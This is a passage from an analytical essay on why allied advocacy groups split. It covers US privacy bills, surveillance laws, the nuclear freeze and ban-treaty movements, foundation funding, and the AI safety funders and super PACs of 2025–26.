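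The same sides quickly formed again over the draft American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). CDT welcomed the draft, and EPIC supported it. The California agency again asked for a federal floor that states could exceed, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the draft's preemption of state law was too narrow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). EFF took a harder position than in 2022, when it asked the House to fix the earlier bill before a vote but did not formally oppose it. In 2024 it told Congress that it opposed the APRA, and it signed two joint letters on state laws.

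One of those letters concerned the Delete Act, which California had passed the year before to give people an easy way to make data brokers delete their information. The first draft of the APRA had no such mechanism. The House committee added one in May, after critics of the draft had asked for a single place to request deletion. Groups that wanted to leave states free to legislate could argue that California had shown what a federal law should contain, while the other side could argue that a federal version would protect people outside California. The letter's signers objected that the federal version lacked the state law's audits and fines and would have stopped California from keeping them.

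The bill failed for another reason. Some Republicans objected to its ban on discriminatory uses of data, and McMorris Rodgers dropped the ban before a committee vote planned for 27 June. Many groups then withdrew their support (Kerry 2026, *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*). Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed private lawsuits, and House Republican leaders reportedly would not take the bill up. McMorris Rodgers's committee never voted.

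The groups that withdrew had been willing to accept preemption if the bill kept its civil rights clause. That clause had helped to unite the 48 signatories of 2022, which included the NAACP, the National Urban League and UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation. For such groups, the ban on discrimination was much of the bill's value, and without it they would have given up state laws for little in return. EFF had a different condition for supporting a bill, and by June 2024 the text met neither condition.

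### Two earlier fights

Privacy groups fought in 1994 over whether to accept a deal on wiretapping, and the dispute split the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The FBI feared that digital telephone networks would defeat its wiretaps and wanted Congress to make phone companies build their systems so that agents could still listen in. Jerry Berman, who led EFF's work in Washington, helped negotiate the resulting law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). He thought some bill like it would pass and that EFF could make it less harmful by taking part. The final text did not apply to internet services, and it made some electronic records harder for police to obtain.

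Many of EFF's supporters were appalled that a civil liberties group had helped write a wiretapping law. EPIC, founded that year, campaigned against the bill. Berman left EFF with several colleagues and founded CDT, and EFF moved its headquarters to San Francisco.

In the model, existing law stays in place when a group refuses a deal. Berman instead expected a worse bill to pass if EFF refused, so he thought refusing would leave EFF worse off than under existing law. His critics thought that the bill could be stopped, or that EFF should not help write it whatever happened. If they objected because they thought the bill could be stopped, the two sides could have agreed on every clause and still divided over what would happen if EFF refused.

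Privacy groups do not divide consistently into those that compromise and those that refuse. CDT, which grew out of a compromise, did compromise in 2022 and 2024, and EFF refused. But EPIC fought the 1994 bill and supported both later ones.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) changed its position on the USA FREEDOM Act as its alternatives changed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The agency relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. Members of both parties introduced the bill that October to end the collection, and EFF backed it.

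In May 2014, House leaders loosened the definitions that were supposed to prevent mass collection, and EFF withdrew its support. EFF then supported a stronger Senate version, which failed that November. Sponsors introduced a weaker version in spring 2015, which EFF supported as a step forward.

On 7 May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by the ACLU that Section 215 had never authorised the mass collection of phone records. Although the bill had not changed, EFF withdrew its support again and asked Congress to restore the stronger reforms of 2013. Section 215 was also due to expire at the start of June, so the government would lose the disputed power if Congress did nothing. Other civil liberties groups kept backing the bill, which became law on 2 June.

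The accept-or-refuse model can reproduce EFF's change of mind with invented numbers. The doubtful group from the second section put the chance of winning a stronger bill later at 0.6. With *f* set at 0.5, because Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after passing a reform, the group accepts the bill, by 69 to 54. If the ruling then raises the value of existing law from 0 to 40, accepting is still worth 69, but refusing is worth 70, because the group keeps the 40 even if the stronger bill fails. The group now refuses, although its goals, its forecast and the bill have not changed.

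In this example, a better fallback matters only because accepting might close off something better. If *f* were 0, the group would still accept. The ruling probably also made EFF more hopeful about a stronger bill, which would give it another reason to refuse. As with tobacco in 1997, advocates had gone to court and improved what they would have without a deal, so they had less reason to accept one.

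### The states as a fallback

The same thing has happened to privacy law, more slowly. By June 2026, 22 states had general privacy laws, up from five when the House committee approved the ADPPA. That month a House subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, which Republicans had written without Democrats. The bill would override state laws that "relate to" its provisions, a broader test than "covered by", and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

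| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (April 2024 draft) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies may collect | What the service requires, or a listed purpose | What the service requires, or a listed purpose | What is relevant to purposes they disclose |
| Private lawsuits | After two years, with limits | At once, with limits | None |
| State laws overridden | Those "covered by" the bill, with exceptions | Those "covered by" the bill, with exceptions | Those that "relate to" the bill |
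| EPIC | Supported | Supported | Opposed |
| EFF | Asked for changes | Opposed | Opposed |

EFF and EPIC now both oppose the SECURE Data Act. EFF's *The SECURE Data Act is Not a Serious Piece of Privacy Legislation* (2026) repeats its earlier objections to preemption and the lack of a right to sue. But EPIC had accepted preemption twice before. In her *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that EPIC had supported the earlier bills because it thought their rules were largely stronger than existing state laws. She called weak rules combined with broad preemption "worse than having no federal data privacy law at all".

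EPIC's reasoning therefore stayed the same, but the bill is much weaker than its predecessors and the state laws it would replace are stronger. Either change might have been enough to lose EPIC's support, so the 2026 bill is less clear evidence for the effect of a fallback than the 2015 ruling. But the two changes are connected, because EPIC compares each bill with existing state law. Fitzgerald said that twelve states, with 80 million people, require companies to honour a browser setting that refuses targeted advertising and data sales. The SECURE Data Act would instead give the Secretary of Commerce three years to report on whether such a setting is feasible.

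Maryland's legislators based their limit on data collection on the one in the ADPPA, the federal bill that failed in 2022. Marylanders would therefore gain less from that bill today than they would have then. Kerry expects more state officials to resist preemption now that more of them have laws to defend. Some might still bargain, though. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, a leading force behind that state's strong law, had been willing to support a federal law that overrode it if the protections were at least as good.

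State laws protect people less than their number suggests, though. Fitzgerald argued that many of them follow a model that technology companies first drafted, and EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund gave Virginia's an F in a joint scorecard. Twenty-eight states have no general privacy law. If the ADPPA would otherwise have become law, its opponents' refusal has so far deprived people in those states of four years of protection. The opponents were right that states would keep legislating, but failure did "forestall progress" in Congress for years, as the 48 signatories had warned.

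The SECURE Data Act was still in committee at the end of August (LegiScan, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Bracy, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, 2026), so from January they will decide which bills advance. They will still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. If Republicans continue to insist on preemption, privacy groups will have to decide whether a new bill is worth overriding the privacy laws of 22 states.

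## What divided the movement against nuclear weapons?

In the early 1980s most American peace groups united behind one demand, a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Although the freeze had no equivalent of the preemption clauses that divided privacy groups, its supporters still split, mostly when Congress had to write the demand into legislation and then decide which weapons to fund.

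### One demand with several meanings

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed the freeze in 1979. Older peace groups, including the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, were already asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons on its own. Forsberg told them that if they asked the same of the Soviet Union, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Forsberg had earlier suggested a second goal, non-intervention abroad, but dropped it. The goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

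Three state senate districts in western Massachusetts passed the first nuclear freeze referendum in November 1980. In March 1981 a national conference of peace groups adopted the freeze as a common strategy, and within two years every state had freeze campaigns, according to *The Nuclear Freeze*, a mid-1980s National Academies chapter. In an April 1982 poll, 74% of Americans supported a freeze that both sides could verify and 18% opposed it.

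Pacifists could support the freeze as a first step towards abolition. Arms control professionals could support it because it would preserve a rough balance between the superpowers and stop a new generation of missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before launch. Such weapons make war more likely in a crisis, since each government may fear losing its missiles unless it fires first. People who thought nuclear deterrence immoral could sign the same petition as people who wanted to make it safer. Meyer's *How to Save the World* describes a similar alliance against antiballistic missiles, which shoot down other missiles. Some members wanted to preserve deterrence, and others wanted to end the arms race.

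Professionals who supported the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) divided over the proposed nuclear freeze. Some endorsed it. Others thought it would take years to negotiate and would distract from SALT II, a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed but the Senate had not ratified. Still others shared these doubts but endorsed the freeze anyway, because they wanted to push President Reagan back into negotiations.

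The campaign could tolerate these differences partly because it never issued an authoritative, detailed text. A real agreement, for example, would have to deal with the many aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. Freeze supporters suggested allowing new aircraft only if they were conventional, allowing one-for-one replacements, or leaving aircraft out and controlling only the warheads. They did not have to choose among these options while the campaign was collecting signatures.

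Some pacifists thought a freeze was too small a demand because they saw nuclear weapons as a symptom of a deeper problem and doubted that a freeze would address the other causes of war. Before a United Nations session on disarmament in June 1982, the groups organising the demonstrations fought over whether to campaign only for the freeze or to connect it with other injustices. Patrick Lacefield, who was active in several of them, thought a coalition could include organisations with all sorts of positions, on Cuba or abortion for instance, but could campaign effectively on only a few. The quarrel does not seem to have kept the public away, since about a million people came to the rally in New York.

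Kretschmer describes a more lasting division over tactics. The moderates lobbied politely for gradual cuts because they wanted elected officials to keep listening. Some radicals broke into secure sites, hammered at weapons and poured their own blood on them. Each wing wanted to control the movement, and their distrust of each other grew.

### The freeze in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a nonbinding freeze resolution in March 1982, and two congressmen introduced the same text in the House. Under the resolution, the United States and the Soviet Union were to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze and then negotiate reductions. Reagan rejected the resolution because he believed that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it there. He backed a rival resolution that put cuts to equal levels first and a freeze afterwards.

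On 5 August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the freeze text with one in Reagan's preferred order (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The White House had called or written to nearly every wavering member in the days before the vote, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. Members who wanted to please both the president and the campaigners could vote for Reagan's version and still tell constituents they had voted for a freeze.

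Voting for the campaigners' version did not commit members to much either. About two weeks earlier, the House had voted 311 to 74 against cutting $549.6 million for the Pershing II, a missile that a freeze would have kept out of Europe, according to Voteview, an online database of congressional votes (*97th Congress > House > Vote 544*). Since only 74 members voted for the cut, at least 128 of the 202 who defended the freeze text did not.

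That November the freeze won 25 of 28 state and local ballots. Campaigners claimed it had also brought a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats, which is hard to verify because the country was in a deep recession. In December the House voted 245 to 176, according to Voteview, to remove all $988 million for the MX, a large new missile with ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapon, but that Congress had only held up the money, not cancelled the missile.

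The freeze resolution came back in 1983, and this time its opponents used amendments to delay and complicate it. The House debated them for more than 40 hours over seven weeks, according to Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't*. The final text still put the freeze before reductions, but the freeze would end if reductions did not follow within a set time. Another amendment committed the United States to a vigorous programme of research and safety improvements for its nuclear forces.

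Some of the House's changes to the freeze answered valid objections. If the superpowers froze their bombers but kept improving their air defences, the bombers would gradually become less able to reach their targets, so the House added air defences to the freeze. But this addition made an agreement much harder to negotiate and verify.

The resolution passed on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, and both sides claimed victory. Reagan called it "greatly improved" but still refused to support it (Reagan Library, 1983). Because the resolution was non-binding, under the accept-or-refuse model the campaign gained little by accepting the amended text but also had little reason to reject it, since it could hardly rule out a stronger one.

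Eleven weeks later, on 20 July, members tried to strike the money for buying the MX and lost by 207 to 220, according to Voteview. At least 71 of the 278 members who had voted for the freeze did not vote to strike the money. They were not necessarily hypocritical, because the resolution set objectives for negotiations, and a member could believe that the Soviet Union would negotiate more seriously if the United States was building a new missile. But the MX was the kind of weapon that the campaigners wanted a freeze to stop.

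### The build-down plan

Several moderate senators thought Reagan's negotiating position was one-sided and the freeze was flawed. They proposed a *build-down*, under which a country would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. Both superpowers could then modernise while their arsenals shrank. Deploying one MX missile, which carried ten warheads, would mean retiring twenty old ones. Under a freeze, the number of warheads would stay the same and the MX would not be deployed.

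People who mainly wanted fewer warheads could therefore prefer the build-down, while those who mainly feared accurate new missiles could prefer the freeze. The two groups disagreed about what made nuclear war likely, so better drafting would not have settled the dispute. However, the senators behind the build-down were not part of the freeze campaign, so the dispute was more a competition for moderate votes than a split within a camp.

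The Senate Foreign Relations Committee could not find a majority for either plan and sent both to the full Senate. On 31 October 1983 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside. It then voted 84 to 13 against setting the build-down aside, on condition that its sponsors withdraw it. By then Reagan's negotiators had adopted a more detailed version of the plan. The build-down had given senators who voted against the freeze another way to support arms control.

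In December 1983 the freeze campaign decided to ask Congress for a binding measure. It would end funding for tests of nuclear warheads and for the testing and deployment of new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. Members could no longer support the freeze and vote for the MX missile, so the campaign lost some congressional supporters. By the spring of 1984 the freeze was one of several competing arms control proposals, according to the National Academies. The loss was probably smaller than it looked, since the members who left had been voting for the MX anyway.

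The Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze in 1984 and lost badly to Reagan. The campaign also faded for reasons other than the movement's divisions. Meyer argues that movements against nuclear weapons usually decline when governments appear to be dealing with the problem, because a simple demand then seems less urgent. By this account, the Reagan administration's return to arms control was both a success for the movement and a cause of its decline. *Freezing out the public* (Entman and Rojecki, 1993) suggests that news coverage may also have limited the movement's influence.

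Wittner goes further than Meyer and credits the campaign and other disarmament groups with achieving the campaign's objectives by the early 1990s. That claim is hard to judge because the end of the Cold War gave both governments other reasons to stop building nuclear weapons. But if Wittner is even partly right, a movement can divide over tactics, fail to get its joint proposal enacted, and still get much of what it wanted.

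### Frame disputes in Austin

Local activists, unlike members of Congress, usually leave no public record of their disagreements. The sociologist Robert Benford studied disputes among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, in the 1980s. *You Could Be the 100th Monkey* (Benford 1993), another paper on the movement, used data from a four-year field study. Fieldwork suits this subject because a researcher who follows groups for years can hear arguments they don't publicize.

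Benford divided the disputes into three types. *Framing and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) summarises them. In a *diagnostic* dispute, activists disagree about what the problem is or what causes it. According to *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter, some Austin groups wanted to concentrate on the underlying causes of the arms race, such as the power of the weapons industry, while others wanted to focus on particular policies and politicians.

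When Forsberg proposed her nuclear freeze, the wider movement had a *prognostic* dispute, one about what to do. The peace groups had to decide whether the United States should freeze its arsenal first or only together with the Soviet Union, and they could disagree about that even if they agreed about the danger.

The last type, a *frame resonance* dispute, is about "how reality should be presented so as to maximize mobilization". For example, the first draft of a California freeze referendum would also have moved money from nuclear weapons to "human needs". Polls predicted that it would lose, so the organisers cut the transfer, and voters passed the measure. But the cut also changed what the measure would do. A dispute about presentation can easily become a dispute about policy, especially for a group that joined because of the part being dropped.

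Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied two West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s, proposed that a campaign can attract a wider range of groups by taking on more problems, as long as people see a plausible connection between them. Many California voters may not have seen a connection between missiles and social spending, or they may have opposed the spending.

Benford found that these disputes were pervasive and affected how the movement was organised, how its groups dealt with one another and how activists saw themselves. According to Kretschmer's summary, the groups at the radical and moderate ends of the movement had the most trouble, both internally and with other groups, and fell apart when they could not resolve it. In Austin, the groups furthest apart seem to have had the worst quarrels, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that people are most hostile to those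 who resemble them most. The trouble inside each group fits the theory better.

He also concluded that the disputes both harmed and helped the movement. Kretschmer's account of feminists in the anti-nuclear movement suggests how conflict can help. At conferences and protests in the early 1980s, women confronted the mostly white leaders over racial insensitivity and tactics that did not suit every community. Kretschmer considers these fights painful but necessary. A split can also give potential members more kinds of groups to join. For example, someone who would never trespass at a weapons plant might still join a group that writes to senators.

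Arguments about the problem and the solution may be worth having if they lead to a clear answer. Daniel Cress and David Snow studied 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and found that a well-developed account of the problem, the solution or both was the condition most consistently present when the organisations got what they wanted. This doesn't mean that internal arguments produced those accounts, and a group could argue for years without reaching one.

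Benford's study shows that allies can argue persistently even when no bill, and so no lock-in clause, forces them to take sides. It cannot show how common such arguments are elsewhere. Austin was a liberal city in a more conservative state, and its activists may have differed from those in Boston or New York. Other researchers have since found similar disputes among opponents of the death penalty, in a Black feminist collective, in American labour unions and in the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s, so they aren't peculiar to Texas or to the left. But these are also individual cases, and Benford (1997) himself complained that research on framing favoured particular cases over systematic studies.

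The study also provides little evidence about whether such disputes defeat legislation, because local groups in Austin had little influence over a vote in Congress whether or not they agreed.

### The 2017 ban treaty

The movement is now divided mainly over the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a majority of the world's countries adopted at the United Nations in 2017. Countries that join may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host another country's. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined.

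*The resonance of the humanitarian* (2018) points out that most governments agree nuclear disarmament is necessary but not on how to achieve it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, obliges its members to pursue disarmament, but the nuclear powers have been slow to do so, and a conference to review the treaty failed in 2015. Campaigners for a ban tried to shift the debate from which weapons a country needs for its security to what nuclear weapons would do to people. In Reed's summary, they reasoned that the weapons have to go because the consequences would be too great for anyone to cope with.

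Supporters of pursuing a ban first argue that waiting for the nuclear powers gives those countries a veto. Countries without nuclear weapons can write a ban themselves, and its supporters hope it will make the weapons as unacceptable as chemical weapons are now. A country that wants to keep its weapons would then have to justify an exception to a general rule, whereas a treaty that limits their number implies that the permitted number is acceptable.

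Supporters of step-by-step limits want the nuclear powers to agree on verifiable caps and cuts, starting with the United States and Russia, which have most of the weapons. They point out that a treaty cannot remove any warheads if the countries that own them don't join. They also argue that governments keep nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, so disarmament has to go together with better security. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank that favours strong nuclear deterrence, describes a similar tension between people who focus on the weapons and those who focus on why leaders want them. It adds that disarmament activists have far more influence over democracies than over dictatorships. If so, a ban could put more pressure on London and Paris than on Moscow and Beijing.

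This is a serious objection, but influence can also be indirect. In Meyer's account, Western protest helped bring Reagan back to arms control, which gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room to continue his reforms. Future movements, though, can hardly count on a leader like Gorbachev.

Much of this disagreement is about sequence, as it was in 1982, when both House resolutions contained a freeze and reductions but in a different order. The gap is wider now, and not all of the disagreements are narrow. Some supporters of step-by-step limits want to reach zero eventually, while others want to keep a smaller, more stable arsenal indefinitely, which is much further from a ban.

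Campaign groups can publicly support both the ban on nuclear weapons and a new agreement between Washington and Moscow, so they can avoid an outright split. They still have to decide how to spend their staff's time, which has become harder as foundations have stopped funding nuclear work. The choice is harder for NATO's non-nuclear members, because joining the ban would mean giving up the protection of American nuclear weapons.

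New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Supporters of the ban can argue that the step-by-step approach no longer has a treaty limiting these forces, and that the ban has no expiry date. Their critics can answer that the ban did not prevent the loss of these limits, and that limits on the largest arsenals are now more urgent.

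The treaty's expiry should make some groups more willing to accept a modest deal. When a court ruling improved the Electronic Frontier Foundation's fallback in 2015, the group became less willing to accept the surveillance bill then before Congress. Supporters of arms control now have a worse fallback, so even a simple promise by both governments to keep to the old caps is worth more to them than it was while the treaty was in force. Supporters of the ban might also back such a promise if they think it would not harm their own campaign, but they have a reason to refuse if they expect governments to use it as an excuse to delay disarmament for another fifteen years.

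## Does competition for funding drive allies apart?

Allied groups often apply to the same foundations and write to the same donors, so a shortage of money could turn them into rivals. A surplus could also divide them by paying for more groups with narrower purposes. Sociologists have argued for both possibilities, and both can happen in one movement at different times.

### Scarcity and crowding

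In *Social Movement Industries*, Zald and McCarthy (1979) treated groups with similar goals much as economists treat firms that sell similar products. They predicted that such groups would clash more when spare money ran short. Their example was a quarrel between the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. The two had separated in 1957 so that donors could keep deducting gifts to the Fund from their taxes. Few people knew they were separate, and donations meant for one often went to the other. They had argued before, but the fight became harsher as money for civil rights groups declined, and by 1979 the NAACP had decided to try to stop the Fund from using its initials.

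Zald and McCarthy expected less conflict between groups that ask little of their supporters, because a person can give to several of them. Giving to one also makes someone more likely to give to another. But when only a few foundations fund a cause, a grant to one group often means a rejection for another, and the rejected groups may attack the legitimacy of those that were funded.

When funding is growing, the same theory predicts more groups and little open conflict. In the early 1970s the ACLU added opposition to the Vietnam War, women's rights and abortion to its work on free speech, and gained tens of thousands of members. Its new causes put it in competition with the National Organization for Women and several anti-war groups, but they hardly quarrelled. Friends of the Earth broke away from the Sierra Club after an argument over tactics, but the Sierra Club still lent it a mailing list.

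When the ACLU later defended the right of Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, membership renewals fell drastically, because many of the newer members had joined for other reasons. An organisation with such a mixed membership has reason to be nervous about taking any controversial position, including one on a bill.

These were hypotheses illustrated with examples. Soule and King (2008), in *Competition and resource partitioning in three social movement industries*, came closer to a test by applying a theory about businesses. In that theory, when a few large brewers all make beer for the average drinker, microbreweries can survive by serving unusual tastes. Soule and King used New York Times reports of protests between 1960 and 1986 to follow peace, women's and environmental groups active in New York State. They recorded how narrow each group's goals and tactics were and whether the group survived.

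Soule and King found that competition led groups to specialise, and that specialists were less likely to survive except where a few organisations dominated the movement. The result is about competition, although activists sometimes take it to mean that wealth breeds factions, and Wrenn cites it that way in *Why Can't We All Just Get Along*, an essay on the animal rights movement. Competition can grow in a boom as well as in a slump. If a movement's income doubles while the number of groups quadruples, the average group has half as much money as before.

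Soule and King measured specialisation rather than conflict, and their data leave out groups that never took part in a protest. Whether specialisation leads to splits probably depends on what the groups specialise in. Zald and McCarthy expected groups with different tasks to cooperate easily. During the Freedom Rides, when activists rode buses through the South to challenge segregation, the NAACP strained its budget to defend in court members of another organisation, the Congress of Racial Equality.

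This division of labour can still divide allies when a joint proposal trades away one kind of work. A group that specialises in lawsuits loses more than its allies from a bill that limits lawsuits. In the accept-or-refuse model, existing law is worth more to that group, so it may refuse a deal that its allies accept, even when nobody is competing for donors.

In *Niche Activism*, a study of Chicago's gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender movement, Levitsky (2007) concluded that neither competition for resources nor ideology sufficiently explained why groups specialised. She examined how activists combined very different organisations into one movement with a shared identity. Groups that see their differences as a division of labour may find it easier to tolerate an ally's compromise.

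### What foundations reward

Foundations can also change what groups ask for. *Foundations of feminism*, a study of nearly 6,500 grants between 1970 and 1990, found that funders played a critical role in dividing the American women's movement into subgroups, such as battered women and lesbians, with increasingly narrow policy claims. By funding groups that represented particular women, foundations helped decide which claims would last.

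Two scholars interviewed by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, described funders influencing groups more directly. Megan Ming Francis found that philanthropy shifted the NAACP from its early campaign against lynching and mob violence towards lawsuits over education. Erica Kohl-Arenas found that foundations repeatedly encouraged California's farmworker movement to provide services and avoid radical politics. By narrowing what each movement pursued, funders may have reduced disagreement among the groups they funded while giving the groups they didn't fund a grievance.

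The way a foundation awards money also affects whether groups cooperate. Zald and McCarthy predicted that funders would encourage conflict by choosing one proposal among many, and cooperation by giving grants to coalitions. The Ford Foundation itself set up a coalition, the Southwest Council of La Raza, to unite local Mexican-American organisations. But competition can grow even when there is more money. When institutions increased their funding for New York City's tenants' movement, the movement gained a wider variety of organisations and more competition for the funds.

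Money can also strengthen one side of an existing disagreement. In *Professionalization, Factionalism, and Social Movement Success*, Wrenn (2016) analysed animal rights movement publications from 1980 to 2013. As some groups professionalised and became better at raising money, they seemed to provoke new radical factions, and also gained the means to marginalise them. Wrenn is an activist who values radical factions, which may have influenced her account of the professional groups.

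Funders' influence is hard to prove in any of these cases because foundations choose grantees they already agree with. A group that supports its funder's favourite policy may have supported it before the grant. Better evidence would be a group that changed its position after receiving the money, or a grant agreement that required the change. Timing can also rule out a grant as the cause of a quarrel, if the money arrived after the quarrel began.

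### Tobacco, climate, privacy and nuclear weapons

In tobacco control, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation was already financing Tobacco-Free Kids when Matthew Myers entered the settlement talks in 1997. But Myers and the local activists who opposed him had chosen their different methods long before then, so the foundation probably did not create that difference. It did pay for a national organisation with staff in Washington, which gave Myers's side a better chance of taking part in negotiations.

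The money also caused resentment, much as Zald and McCarthy would have predicted. The activists who picketed Tobacco-Free Kids suggested that it hoped to profit from the settlement. There is documentary evidence of the foundation's funding but not of this motive.

A proposal can provide money for advocacy groups, as the 1998 tobacco settlement did for the Truth Initiative. Advocates may want that money because it would do good, because it might pay their salaries, or both. Opponents who say advocates only want the salaries are usually guessing at their motives.

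The large climate foundations concentrated on cap-and-trade until the federal bill failed in 2010, then changed course. Here too the funding came before the split over the bill. It probably helped hold together the environmental groups that were negotiating with companies, but it could not bring in Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which opposed the bill. When funders agree on one policy, the groups they fund can seem to represent the whole movement until a bill reaches Congress and other groups have to take a position.

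Some groups had little foundation money to lose. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) covers foundation grants to environmental groups between 1961 and 2000. Grassroots environmental justice groups, which campaign against pollution in poor and minority communities, received less than 1% of environmental grants in earlier decades and 3.7% in 2000. Similar groups in Washington State later complained that others had written carbon laws without them. A group with two employees has a harder time joining a year of negotiations than one with fifty, so unequal funding may lead to small groups being excluded and then refusing to support the result. But those groups also disliked the laws themselves, and more staff would not have changed that.

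Privacy advocates often suspect that company money causes these splits. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) takes donations from technology companies, and it has been more willing than the Electronic Frontier Foundation to accept federal bills that override state laws, which companies want. But donations to CDT can't explain the 1994 split, because CDT was founded as a result of it. In 2022 CDT also backed a bill that would let people sue companies, which many companies opposed. Company money wouldn't explain why the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and dozens of civil rights and consumer groups backed the bill too.

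Peace groups in the nuclear freeze campaign had argued over what to demand before most of the money arrived. Funders came late but had a large effect, according to *Always Playing Catch Up*, an article about philanthropy and social movements.

The MacArthur Foundation's recent exit from nuclear work is a better test of scarcity because it removed a major source of grants while the remaining groups still disagreed about the 2017 ban treaty. That dispute began before the exit, so the loss of money did not cause it. But a shortage can force groups to choose between campaigns they could otherwise run at the same time.

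### Who pays for AI safety

AI safety groups, which work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, depend on very few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, but its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it also directed more than $200 million from other donors that year. The table shows estimates for the larger funders, taken from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants. Many are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another.

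| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Across all the funders in the digest, AI safety grants should roughly triple in 2026, while Coefficient Giving's share should fall from nearly three-quarters to a little over half. With money this plentiful, Zald and McCarthy would expect many new groups and little open fighting over grants. A general shortage of money is therefore unlikely to explain disputes among AI safety groups in 2026.

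However, the abundant funding may not reach the groups that lobby. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues for more large funders partly because they could pay for things that the existing ones can't, won't or shouldn't. His example is the work of 501(c)(4) organisations, nonprofits that may lobby without limit and take some part in elections. Research groups could have ample money while the groups that argue over bills still compete for a small pool of donors.

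Lewars also describes how dependence on one funder affects daily work, recalling strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He advises wealthy donors for a living and admits the conflict of interest, and he was writing about several causes, not only AI. Still, his account is first-hand evidence that grantees try to guess what the funder wants, which can happen without any pressure from the funder. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications. This may reduce open rivalry, since groups rarely lose to one another in a public contest, but it also leaves them unsure what the funder wants.

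Having more funders can make harmful projects more likely, because if each funder can act alone, a project needs only one enthusiastic backer, even if most would refuse. Lewars accepts this and proposes a handful of large funders who consult each other. Independent funders would make it easier for allied groups to disagree with the majority and survive, which could lead to more public splits and fewer groups that sign on despite private disagreement.

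Much of the new money comes from the AI companies' success. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Lewars estimates that newly rich donors from the industry could bring $37 billion or more to philanthropy. These donors can sincerely want safer AI and still lose money from a law that slows their company down. Their wealth also rises and falls together, so a collapse in the companies' value would cut funding to many safety groups at once. The scarcity that Zald and McCarthy described could then develop quickly in a field crowded with new organisations.

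### The rival political committees

AI money also went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they act independently of the candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

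Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from the AI company Anthropic. The two networks disagree about whether to regulate much at all, so their fight is not a split between allies. It matters here because it made Anthropic a leading funder of the groups that want to regulate AI companies.

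Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, about a quarter, and gave another $20 million in July.

The first of these gifts drew suspicion before its terms were widely known. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented it in February as money for candidates, and many people expected it to pay for political advertisements. An Anthropic spokesperson later told the newsletter Transformer that the company had barred the gift's use in federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). Anthropic (2026) confirmed in July that the restriction covered both gifts and also applied to state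 and local elections.

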